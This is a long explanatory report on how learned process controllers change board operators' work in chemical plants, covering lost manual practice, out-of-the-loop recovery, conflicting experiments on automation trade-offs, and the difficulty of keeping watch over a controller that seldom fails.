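# Board operators' vigilance and manual-control skill when learned controllers run the plant

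## The board operator's job before and after a learned controller takes over

A board operator runs a process unit, such as a distillation column or a furnace, from a control room. The screens at the board are part of the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers, which collect temperature, pressure, flow and level measurements and send commands to valves and pumps. Automatic controllers generate most of those commands, a share that has grown since the 1970s, and the operator enters the rest.

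A learned controller is a recent addition. It is trained on plant data or on a simulator, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves, receives a numerical score for the results and shifts towards moves that score well. Companies tend to introduce one in stages. In the advisory stage it recommends moves, and the operator decides which to enter. Later it receives closed-loop authority, which lets it make moves without having each one approved. The operator stays at the board throughout, but the work changes a good deal.

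### A shift at the board

Rigzone's *What are the duties of a plant operator in oil refining?* (2025) describes the job as keeping the process at its targets and within its alarm limits, changing settings, tuning controllers, and following procedures for start-ups, shutdowns and feed changes. In Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, Axel Lorenz, who heads process automation at Siemens, said operators still spend much of their time going from screen to screen, acknowledging alarms, looking for causes and finding the procedure that applies.

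In *Accurately Determine Console Operator Workload*, published in Chemical Processing, control-room consultants Ian Nimmo and John Moscatelli reported an industry rule of thumb of about 200 control loops per operator, with an upper limit of around 280. They looked for the study behind the rule and found none, and they doubted that counting loops measures the work. A furnace's fuel-gas flow needs more attention than the level in a storage tank, and a unit that takes hot feed straight from its neighbour is harder to run than one with tanks on either side. Where loops are badly tuned, the operator must often adjust them by hand. Two operators with the same number of loops can therefore differ greatly in how much manual control they practise, even before anyone installs a learned controller.

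The operator's job during an upset is also very different from the job during quiet running. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, counted 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in 2022. That averages about 52 every ten minutes, and the worst ten minutes brought 281. People can respond to no more than 10 in that time, according to a summary of the agency's findings by AIHA (2024), an association of industrial hygienists.

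### The layers of control, and what it means to shed one

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers primer *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016) describes several layers of control between the operator and the process. The lowest layer consists of field devices, which include sensors that measure the process and valves and other actuators that act on it. The next layer, called base-layer or regulatory control, is a collection of simple loops that each hold one measurement at a setpoint. If the setpoint for a tank level is 50%, the loop compares the measured level with 50% and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference. The usual loop is a PID controller, which computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The primer estimates that about five billion such loops are running worldwide. An operator can also put a loop in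 manual, which stops the calculation and leaves the valve wherever the operator sets it.

The next layer is advanced process control (APC), conventional software that uses a mathematical model to predict how a whole unit will respond and adjusts many setpoints together. The control-system maker Yokogawa (2022) says APC is weak when material vaporises rapidly, when its composition changes greatly, and when the equipment changes. Yokogawa sells a learned controller for these conditions, but it also sells APC. Another layer coordinates the plant's units for profit.

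The safety system is separate from the controllers. Its interlocks prevent certain actions or shut equipment down when a measurement crosses a hard limit, whatever the controllers are doing. Khalid Alhazmi, an engineer at the Saudi chemical company SABIC, observes in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) that every control layer assumes the process will stay within the range for which that layer was designed. Outside that range, the conventional automatic response consists of alarms and, as a last resort, a trip that shuts the plant down. Any attempt to bring the unit back without a trip is left to the board operator. Shutting down early forfeits production and requires the crew to start up again, and process accidents are concentrated in shutdowns and start-ups.

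A learned controller can operate at more than one level of this structure. Yokogawa distinguishes three uses: suggesting setpoints to a person, entering setpoints into existing loops for the person, and moving valves directly where no conventional loop does the job. At the base layer, *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds that much of the research uses reinforcement learning to tune PID controllers or builds the PID structure into the learned controller, rather than replacing PID control.

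A learned controller's level in the control hierarchy matters most when it is shed, meaning that its own logic, a fault or the operator takes it out of service and its tasks return to people and base-layer control. If the controller has been writing setpoints, the loops below it keep holding the last ones, which gives the operator some time to think. If it has been moving valves directly, there may be no loop below it.

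Loops in the base layer can also shed to manual without anyone noticing. John Rezabek, in Control Global's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024), describes a fired heater during a plant start-up, when the heating value of the fuel gas was swinging widely. The measured temperature rose above the instrument's configured range. By default, the DCS treated the off-scale reading as untrustworthy and switched the loop to manual, holding its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed the change of mode during the busy start-up, and the heater nearly burned. Holding the last output is a common choice; Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* lets engineers choose between that and a preset value when a controller's output fails. Either can be sensible when an instrument is faulty, but both leave the loop uncontrolled, and a crew that has not noticed the shed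 will not know that it needs to adjust the valve by hand.

### One tower at Yokkaichi

The best-documented case of a learned controller taking over control moves from board operators is a distillation tower in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR when the project began in August 2020 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Butadiene is hard to separate because the other substances in the feed boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid level in the tower has to stay steady or quality suffers, and the plant wanted to heat the tower with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain and changes in air temperature kept disturbing the balance. Staff had tried and failed to automate two key valves with the DCS and with APC, so operators moved them by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS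 put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

Yokogawa and the plant built a simulator of the tower and trained a reinforcement-learning controller on it. Engineers compared the controller's behaviour with past operating records, including records of problems, and then with live data. They also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. When the engineers could not explain its behaviour or saw no clear energy saving, they retrained it.

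The advisory stage lasted six months. Operators reviewed each recommendation and, if they accepted it, typed the valve setting into the DCS themselves. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said the long review reduced risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

The controller then took over closed-loop control, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active. It ran the two valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover. A revised version went into service that April, after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over the following year it coped with swings of about 40°C in outdoor temperature and used 40% less steam than manual control had. It has been in routine use for more than four years.

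In interviews for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalled that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was using the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. The operators have since become comfortable with it, and one of the staff now puts its reliability at 100%.

One round of adjustment every 15 minutes makes about 48 rounds in a 12-hour shift, and in closed loop the operator makes none. Over a year the tower needed some 35,000 rounds, so in a rotation of four crews with one operator each on this board, every operator would have made nearly 9,000. These are estimates because the 15-minute interval is approximate, and some rounds may have involved only a quick check and a small adjustment. But even if half of them taught the operator nothing, operators have lost a great deal of practice,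 and one who joined the team after early 2022 may never have had it. If recommendations in the six-month advisory stage came as often as the earlier rounds, the crews together handled roughly 17,500 of them.

The team was unworried about the trial partly because, as one of them put it, they could stop the AI and "go back to normal DCS operation". That would return most of the tower to automatic loops, but someone would have to move these two valves by hand every quarter of an hour, as before the project, in whatever weather or upset led to the stop.

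All of this comes from the user, ENEOS, and the vendor, Yokogawa. They issued the press releases jointly, and the *Control Global* article, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports a talk at a Yokogawa customer conference. This limits what a planner can learn from the case about people, though it is no reason to doubt the 840 hours or the four years, which ENEOS is well placed to know. The companies measured steam, product quality and level. They state that workload and mental stress fell but give no figures, and they report no test of how well the operators could still run the valves. They also don't report what share of recommendations operators rejected, or how many times anyone has stopped the controller since 2022. The case covers a single tower with two valves, which ENEOS chose because the problem was well defined.

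### The two tasks that remain

The standard account of what automation leaves to people long predates learned controllers. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, describes two tasks that remain for the operator once a controller does the routine work. The operator must monitor the automatic system to see that it is working properly and, if it is not, take over or call someone more experienced who can.

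The irony she describes is that the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible, yet leaves the operator whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for them. The two main tasks, monitoring and taking over, are harder than they look. Monitoring requires sustained attention to something that hardly ever goes wrong, and taking over requires skill that the operator no longer uses. The operator needs manual skill to stabilise the process and knowledge of how the plant behaves to find the fault. She also worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have.

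Bainbridge based the paper on other people's studies of operators and pilots, without an experiment of her own, and she had in mind automation much simpler than reinforcement learning. Her argument still applies to Yokkaichi because it depends on what the operator does all day and hardly at all on how the controller works. If anything, it applies more closely now, because conventional control took the predictable moves and left the awkward ones, which kept Yokkaichi's operators in practice. ENEOS deliberately looked for a task that still needed frequent operator action. That is sound engineering, because effective PID and APC loops don't need replacing, but a company that takes the same approach across a site will remove the remaining manual practice first.

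### What each stage still exercises

The table describes the operator's work at four stages. The first three rows draw on the Yokkaichi tower. The fourth is a projection from vendors' current descriptions, in which one person covers more equipment and handles exceptions. The last column is an inference from the tasks, since nobody measured the operators' skills at Yokkaichi.

| Stage | Watches | Decides | Does by hand | Skills still exercised |
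|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Level, heat supply, weather, the response to the last move | When to move, which valve, how far | Sets the valves, about 48 rounds in 12 hours | Predicting the response; size and timing of moves; correcting errors; spotting faults through odd responses |
| Advisory stage | The same measurements, plus the recommendation | Whether to accept | Types in the accepted setting | Judging a proposed move; using the DCS; working out a move only after a rejection |
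| Supervised closed loop | The controller's moves, trends, limits and alarms | Whether to let it run or stop it | Nothing in normal running; the valves after a shed | Monitoring; manual control only in takeovers or arranged practice |
| Closed loop with little supervision | Alarms and exceptions across a wider area | Which problem comes first; whether to take a unit back | Rare takeovers, perhaps on a unit not handled for months | Setting priorities; handling alarms; very little control of any one unit |

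The advisory stage is the easiest to misjudge because it looks like manual control. The operator still enters values for the same valves at the same screen, but no longer has to work out what those values should be. A conscientious operator may still form an opinion before comparing it with the recommendation, which would be good practice, possibly better than manual control alone. But the procedure doesn't require this, and after thousands of sound recommendations the temptation to skip it must be considerable.

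Bainbridge had already identified this difficulty with computer advice. She wrote that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who generate the sequence of actions themselves, that their actions are less well integrated, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent". If the operator only relays instructions, the computer could use a more reliable device instead. Yokogawa wrote in its 2022 release that one benefit of advisory AI is that differences due to operators' proficiency will disappear. Those differences may well disappear from product quality and steam costs, but operators' proficiency might still vary as much as before, and a shift supervisor could then no longer use the trends to see which operators can handle the tower.

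The staff at Yokkaichi said, however, that people can gain know-how by watching the controller, which sometimes makes valve moves that no human would have thought of. That seems right, and an operator who had stopped learning from the tower after ten years might well start again. But the staff also said that a person cannot operate the two valves at the same time, as the controller does, so some of its moves will be of no use to someone who has to take over by hand.

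Industry's own autonomy scales grade the plant, so they do not record any of this. The scale from the consultancy ARC Advisory Group runs from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the facility largely runs itself. In a survey by Schneider Electric, another automation vendor, 400 executives in energy and chemicals put their organisations at 3.52 on average and aimed for 4.02 by 2030. A site could raise its score that much without anyone recording which control moves its operators no longer make.

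### Where the job was heading in 2026

Other companies are introducing autonomous control in stages. Evonik, a German chemical maker developing autonomous plant technology with Siemens, first runs new functions "in observe/advisory modes", then moves them to closed loop within safety boundaries. Its digital chief, Henrik Hahn, described this approach in Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*. Lorenz expects operators to supervise a broader scope than they do today and spend more of their time on exceptions.

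The most ambitious public trial is at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, where the petrochemical producer Borouge and the automation company Honeywell set out to build an AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation (Honeywell, 2025). After a live proof of concept there, Honeywell (2026) introduced the resulting product, Experion Cognition, with commercial release due in the third quarter of 2026. It makes both recommendations and automated decisions, and is designed for abnormal situations, which earlier automation had left to the operator. In several pilots, it predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes ahead.

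Honeywell claims that the product can increase the scope of one person's responsibilities and that it helps less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. The release offers no evidence for either claim beyond the demonstration itself. It gives no count of units per operator before and after, and reports no trial of novices against veterans. The motive is real, since experienced operators are retiring, which ENEOS gave as a reason for its own project. But each change makes the other riskier, because an operator with a wider area gets less practice on each unit, and one who came to the board recently has little earlier practice to draw on. That may not matter while the software runs, but the release does not address what such an operator can do in the hour after it is shed, which a planner needs to know.

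Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, said in November 2026 that hospitals, data centres and refineries run themselves "maybe 95%", with a person left to handle the exceptions, and that the systems have grown so complex that people cannot keep up. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*, also notes Honeywell's interest in selling the AI layer that Kapur proposes as the remedy. In April Kapur had said that the company would probably build systems that are "more augmented and less autonomous", which is slightly at odds with its promotion of autonomous control rooms at a launch two months later.

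There is some evidence that software can handle abnormal situations. Alhazmi connected general-purpose reasoning models to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a common test for control researchers. The models could change setpoints within limits, switch on protective functions that engineers had prepared, run approved procedures or order a shutdown, but they could not operate valves directly. With Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort, the plant stayed within its hard limits in all 39 episodes, whereas it tripped in 15 of them under base-layer control alone. A fixed table of rules also kept the plant running through those 15 episodes, so the comparison with base-layer control somewhat overstates the model's advantage. The model was better at diagnosis, however, and identified the right cause in all 15, compared with 2 for the rule table. Across all the models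 tested, 3 of 156 episodes ended in a trip, one of them because a model intervened in a disturbance that would have settled by itself. Alhazmi did not compare the models with human operators, and he notes that an operator's familiarity with the particular plant is most valuable when the real process differs from the simulator's model of it.

David Strobhar, who has studied operators' workload since the 1980s, forecast how the role will change in *Tasks to Activities* (Chemical Processing, August 2026). He writes that operators once turned valve handles that stuck out through the control-room wall. PID loops took over that work and made the operator a monitor of the control system. Multivariable control, the kind that APC performs, then took over the job of meeting the targets, which left the operator to step in when something goes wrong. Strobhar expects the next operator to do fewer solitary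 tasks and more "activities", by which he means joint work with engineers, maintenance staff, chemists and AI. The operator will contribute judgement. When a unit approaches a limit, he argues, AI can show how similar cases turned out but cannot decide whether to continue, cut rates or shut down, so a person has to be able to object.

Strobhar prefaces his forecast with a list of his own failed predictions, including the paperless office, so nobody should hold him to the details, but his claim about judgement still needs some amendment. In Alhazmi's simulations, the models did choose between continuing production, cutting it and shutting down. They favoured safety over output, running one of the feeds about 19% below the level that the plant's engineered controller used. Alhazmi traces that preference to the operating procedure in the model's instructions. People had still made the value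 judgement, as Strobhar says they must, but they had made it beforehand in a written procedure, away from the board. An operator who disagrees with that judgement during an upset has to know the unit well enough to say why. Strobhar's forecast says a good deal about training people to collaborate and to understand goals, but it doesn't explain how operators will gain that knowledge once they no longer move the valves.

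## What is gained and lost when approving moves gives way to supervising them

A unit usually runs more steadily once its learned controller has closed-loop authority, but the operator may be slower to act when the controller fails or encounters something it cannot handle. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. People who have been watching automation do a task take it over less well than people who have been doing it themselves.

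In their influential paper *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions, and varied how much control people kept. Low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on and where it was heading, was associated with slower decisions after the expert system failed. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The results pointed mainly to a change from active to passive processing, although vigilance and complacency were also possible causes. People who only watch a program choose a route don't have to work out why it is the right one.

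In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) distinguish a control loop, in which a person's decisions change what the machine does, from an information loop, in which the person only knows what is happening. They read Endsley and Kiris as writing mainly about information. A board operator who supervises a learned controller has left the control loop by design. The worry is that the operator will also drop out of the information loop, even with every trend still on the screen.

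### Sixteen people and an invented chemical plant

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, measured both the gains and the losses from this shift on a simulated process. They worked at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, and wanted to know how people and automation should share the work in future reactors. Trained operators were hard to recruit, so they invented a simple chemical plant that beginners could learn to run. The plant heated water, stored it, and mixed it with a fictional chemical in two tanks, one for each customer. Participants had to keep four levels, one temperature and two concentrations within marked ranges.

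A first experiment, in 2014, tested 101 psychology students for about an hour each. Many lost control of the process and never regained it, which made the results hard to interpret. The second experiment used 16 laboratory employees for 10 hours each, four of whom had some experience operating a process. Before the scored trials, each person had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. They then completed four sessions, working for 20 minutes at each of four levels of automation in every session.

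At the manual level, the participant set every valve, pump and heater. At the approval level (which the researchers called "intermediate"), the software proposed a remedy whenever a measurement began to drift and carried it out if the participant confirmed it, though the participant could also make adjustments by hand. At the delegation level ("adaptable"), the participant could hand some or all of the plant's four sections to the software. At the automatic level, the software ran everything while the participant watched and could take back control of any pump or valve. The approval level resembles the advisory stage of a rollout, except that operators in the advisory stage enter accepted moves themselves.

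Each 20-minute run contained two planned changes and two faults. In a planned change, a customer asked for a different concentration or flow, and the participant had a minute to prepare. In a fault, a pump's automation failed or the pump gradually lost flow without explicit warning. Someone then had to switch the pump to manual, if it was not already, and correct its setting. The table gives the average number of seconds, out of one minute, that the process was out of range, and the average number of safety shutdowns in the minute after a fault.

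| Level | Before a planned change | During it | After it | After a fault | Shutdowns after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| Approval | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Delegation | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

Moving from approval to full automation cut the time out of range after a planned change from 6.7 seconds to 1.0, but raised it after a fault from 7.0 to 16.7. Moving from manual control to approval had added only 1.2 seconds after a fault, so nearly all the increase in this experiment came when people stopped approving moves. Delegation gave steady running but not the good recovery the researchers had also hoped for.

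Le Blanc and colleagues report these averages without significance tests, and the participants varied widely. The best participant averaged 2 seconds out of range after a fault, and the worst averaged 35. One person had 23 shutdowns in 29 faults, almost half of the roughly 50 shutdowns that all 16 participants had in about 500 faults. The apparent doubling of shutdowns between approval and automatic control may therefore depend heavily on how that person did at each level, which the report does not show. The time out of range after a fault rises more steadily from level to level and is better evidence.

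Part of the rise may also come from an extra step. A participant in manual control already had the faulty pump in manual, while one at the automatic level had to switch it over before correcting it. That step is a real disadvantage that operators in a plant would also face, but it does not mean that anyone had lost track of the process.

Other features of the experiment probably made the loss look smaller than it would be at a plant. Faults came every ten minutes on average, so participants knew to expect them, and everyone got some manual practice in every session. Nobody had months to grow bored or rusty. Practice still reduced the time out of range after a fault, from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, averaged over all levels.

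The report's summary also states that more automation led to poorer situation awareness, but the scores give that claim much weaker support. The researchers froze the screen three times in each run and asked participants which measurements were out of range and what had happened in the past three minutes. On the first question, participants scored lower in manual control (6.83 out of 7) than at the other levels (about 6.95), though Le Blanc and colleagues point out that the question is easier when nothing is out of range. Scores on the second question fell very slightly with automation, from 5.81 out of 6 in manual control to 5.73 at the automatic level. Participants clearly took longer to recover at the higher levels of automation, but the experiment doesn't establish that this was because they knew less about the process.

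The participants found manual control the most demanding of the four levels and automatic control the least. Their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between levels, although their actual performance differed greatly. A company that asks its crews how they like supervising may well learn that the work is easier, which is true, but not how the crews would handle a fault.

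They also rated the automatic level as the most variable. Their training had taught them to find steady pump speeds, but the software kept starting and stopping the pumps and let concentrations swing within the permitted range. Yokkaichi's operators were similarly unsettled by valve moves they had not thought of. An operator who takes over from a learned controller may find the plant in a condition no operator would have chosen, and the Idaho averages do not separate that difficulty from the others.

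### Eighteen experiments, and where the loss begins

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then by result, treating results as tied unless they differed significantly. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation brought a better result, −1 if every increase brought a worse one, and 0 if there was no pattern.

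Routine performance tended to improve as automation increased, with an average tau of +0.51 across 16 experiments. Performance when people had to resume the task by hand after a breakdown tended to worsen, with an average tau of −0.34 across nine experiments. Situation awareness (−0.29) and self-rated workload (−0.24) also tended to fall. Tau measures how consistently an outcome rises or falls with automation, so a planner cannot use the −0.34 to estimate how much longer a takeover will last.

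The studies behind the averages also disagree considerably. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had a tau of −0.84 both for performance after the failure and for situation awareness. Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), from which the Idaho researchers took their approval level, reports an experiment in which 30 people ran a dynamic control task through several failures. Its tau was only 0.03 for performance after a failure, and +0.60 for situation awareness.

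Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that the harm sets in mainly when automation selects actions as well as analysing information. Six of the experiments compared systems that selected actions with systems that did not. Among these, the tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six measured such performance. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both, and reported the later one in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012).

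If they are right about the line, a learned controller crosses it in the advisory stage, as soon as it recommends a move. Bainbridge's warning about people who follow computer advice supports this. In the Idaho results, most of the loss came later, when approval ended. The two may be compatible, because the Idaho software made a proposal only when a measurement was drifting and left people free to act before that. An advisory controller that recommends a setting every 15 minutes leaves the operator much less to work out. How much operators lose in the step to closed loop would then depend on how actively they had judged recommendations before it, and a crew that had been accepting them by habit might lose little more.

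### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway doubt that any of this applies to professional operators. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Those four show almost no trade-off. One found better routine performance with more automation, two found no difference and one found worse performance. Only two of the four measured performance after a breakdown, and neither found an effect.

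The main evidence in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) comes from a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control of an entire nuclear plant. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Greater automation did not affect workload or the crews' handling of failures. Situation awareness rose with automation, and the effect was large. Its partial eta-squared was 0.30, which means the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors in the analysis.

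Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describes other simulator studies with similar results. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators helped out when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew had lost track of the situation and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that performance had not declined as expected. However, the study had no less automated condition for comparison. In an earlier experiment at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on failures, awareness or workload. One table in the presentation lists the participants as licensed operators, but according to another part, most were engineers, who worked alone rather than in crews.

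Evidence from outside nuclear simulators also raises doubt. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe reports that workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruption. Performance also varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. However, a disruption in the work is different from losing the automation.

### Why the experiments disagree

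The most convincing explanation is that the experiments involved different kinds of failure. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, observed that in the main Halden experiment a relief valve failed to close while the software that supported the crew kept working. A crew with more help might well handle a stuck valve at least as well as one with less. In Idaho, the participants had to override the automation and do its job. Skraaning and Jamieson responded in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, and used three aviation events to show how varied real failures are.

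They have a point, and a planner should prepare both for a valve that sticks while a learned controller is running normally and for a controller that drops out. But the Halden result applies to the stuck valve, and gives little reason to think a crew could take over well from a controller that has just dropped out.

The type of task also matters. A crew following a written procedure can see which step comes next, and many steps can wait a minute, but the concentration in a mixing tank keeps drifting while the operator works out what has happened. In this respect, the Idaho toy plant is closer to the tower at Yokkaichi than the Halden procedures are, though Halden is closer in its operators, screens and plant size.

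Expertise is a plausible explanation, but nobody has properly isolated its effect. Licensed operators know their plant and may quickly regain an understanding of its state, even after a long period of monitoring. But the Halden crews differed from the Idaho participants in task and equipment as well as training, and Le Blanc and colleagues give no separate results for their four experienced participants. A proper test would put experts and novices through the same failures on the same process. Even if expertise does protect operators, they must first acquire it, and skill fade could weaken the protection over the years.

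Some of the null results are due to low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect that exists. The main Halden experiment had eight crews, which Wickens and colleagues thought might be too few to reveal a difference in handling failures. The two studies of professionals that found no effect after a breakdown had six and 20 participants. The meta-analysis counted an undetected difference as no difference, so small studies pulled its averages towards zero.

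Low statistical power cannot explain why situation awareness rose at Halden, but the choice of measure might. The researchers asked operators which plant measurements were important. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also pointed out that the operators rated their own out-of-the-loop difficulty higher as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that those ratings fit the lumberjack effect. The ratings deserve some weight because the operators knew the work, but they can't settle the question, since the Idaho participants missed large differences in their own performance. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their reply to the critique.

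They also object to the idea of a level of automation. At Halden they tried to grade six realistic scenarios by counting and timing what the controllers, the protection systems and the operators did, but they could give a scenario almost any level, depending on the formula. A board operator's job would be just as hard to grade, because it combines hundreds of base-layer loops, perhaps some APC, and a learned controller on two valves. Someone planning a rollout can manage this problem by leaving the scale aside and listing the decisions that will pass from the operator to the controller. But "high automation" may mean very different things in different experiments.

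None of these experiments used a learned controller, and none tested board operators who had supervised one for months. If a controller that makes continuous adjustments is shed, it is reasonable to expect operators to recover more slowly once they have stopped approving its moves. How much more slowly is unknown for trained operators, and the times measured in the Idaho experiment should not be applied to a real plant.

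### How many good changes make up for a bad fault

It is still tempting to add the Idaho figures up. After a planned change, automatic control saved 5.7 seconds out of range compared with approval (6.7 − 1.0). After a fault, it cost an extra 9.7 seconds (16.7 − 7.0). If there are *n* planned changes for every fault, automatic control has the lower total when

5.7 × *n* > 9.7,

which means when *n* is greater than about 1.7. Against manual control the saving is 7.0 seconds, the cost is 10.9, and the break-even point is about 1.6. Counting the minute of the change itself brings both figures down to about 1 or slightly less. With 100 planned changes per fault, automatic control would be out of range for about 117 seconds and approval for 677. Most plants make far more planned changes than they have controller failures, so on this measure automatic control wins easily.

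Counting shutdowns does not clearly reverse the result. Around planned changes, Le Blanc and colleagues recorded nine shutdowns with manual control, three with approval, four with delegation and one with automatic control. Automatic control therefore had eight fewer shutdowns than manual control around planned changes, but it had roughly eight more after a similar number of faults. In a plant with several planned changes per fault, it would come out ahead of manual control on shutdowns too. It had only two fewer shutdowns than approval around planned changes, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

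The sum misleads because it treats every second out of range as equally bad. At a real plant, a slightly wrong concentration wastes some product, while an unnoticed switch to manual, like the one Rezabek described, can burn a furnace. The sum also caps each fault at 60 seconds, because the researchers measured only the first minute after it. A shutdown reset the simulated process to a neutral state, so the worst outcome may even have ended the count early.

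Suppose that supervising instead of approving leads to one additional serious accident per 1,000 faults, and that each such accident does as much harm as a year of running out of range. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this adds the equivalent of 31,500 seconds out of range to the average fault. Automatic control would then need more than 5,500 planned changes per fault to break even, up from two. Both assumptions are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on them.

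The Idaho experiment was too small to measure how often rare outcomes follow a fault. Its participants met about 127 faults at each level, and an outcome that follows one fault in 1,000 would have nearly a nine in ten chance of not appearing in that many. A company can measure its savings in normal running within weeks, but it has to estimate the harm a rare bad takeover could do from how fast the unit can become dangerous, what the interlocks would catch, and whether a safe park could hold the unit until the operator has caught up.

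## Keeping watch over a controller that seldom fails

The harm from a controller fault depends partly on when somebody notices it. An operator who sees a learned controller going wrong an hour before the first alarm can stop it calmly while the unit is still steady. Companies that run a controller in supervised closed loop rely on the board operator to notice faults that early, but a person who watches a reliable machine all day is poorly suited to doing so.

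### Faults that look like normal running

A supervising operator has to watch for wrong control moves, slow process drifts, faulty sensors feeding the controller, and conditions unlike any in its training data. The screen can look normal during any of these.

A controller's wrong move is hard to recognise because the operator has nothing to compare it with. Bainbridge pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. If a computer takes in more measurements than a person can, and faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable on the whole. Dead time, the delay between a move and the first visible response, makes this harder because the controller may have made several other moves before the effect of the first one appears.

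Slow drift is hard to see because a good controller corrects for it. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is beyond control. If deposits gradually coat the tubes of a steam heater, for example, the control loop opens the steam valve a little further each day, from 50% to 60% and eventually to 95%, to keep the temperature at its setpoint. The operator sees a flat temperature trend until the valve is fully open. The temperature then starts to fall, and the operator has no more steam to add. Someone who tracked the valve position over weeks would have had plenty of warning. A learned controller that moves several valves could spread the correction among them, so that none moves far enough to attract attention.

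A bad sensor can make control look better than it is. If a thermometer reads two degrees low, the controller adds heat until the reading returns to its target. The trend then shows the target temperature while the process runs too hot, and staff may discover the error only from a laboratory sample or an unusually high steam bill.

A learned controller still produces a valve setting when the feed is unfamiliar or the day is hotter than any in its training data. That setting appears in the same place and format as all the others. Unless engineers have added an indicator, the operator cannot tell from the screen that the controller is extrapolating.

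Closed-loop control also removes an informal safeguard. Bainbridge noted that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the measurements they use for control, though they may be no better than anyone else at noticing changes in other measurements. The operators at Yokkaichi looked at their tower about every 15 minutes because they had two valves to set. Once the controller sets the valves, that task no longer prompts them to look, so they have to remember to do it.

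### Mackworth's clock

Research on this kind of watching began during the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers were searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more of the blips on their screens as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

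Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and report its occasional double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about the work of tank crews and similar teams, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of the total loss occurred within the first 15 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

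*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from roughly 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to a little over 50% in the other two. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be more attentive had no effect, which suggests that telling operators to watch the controller carefully is a weak safeguard.

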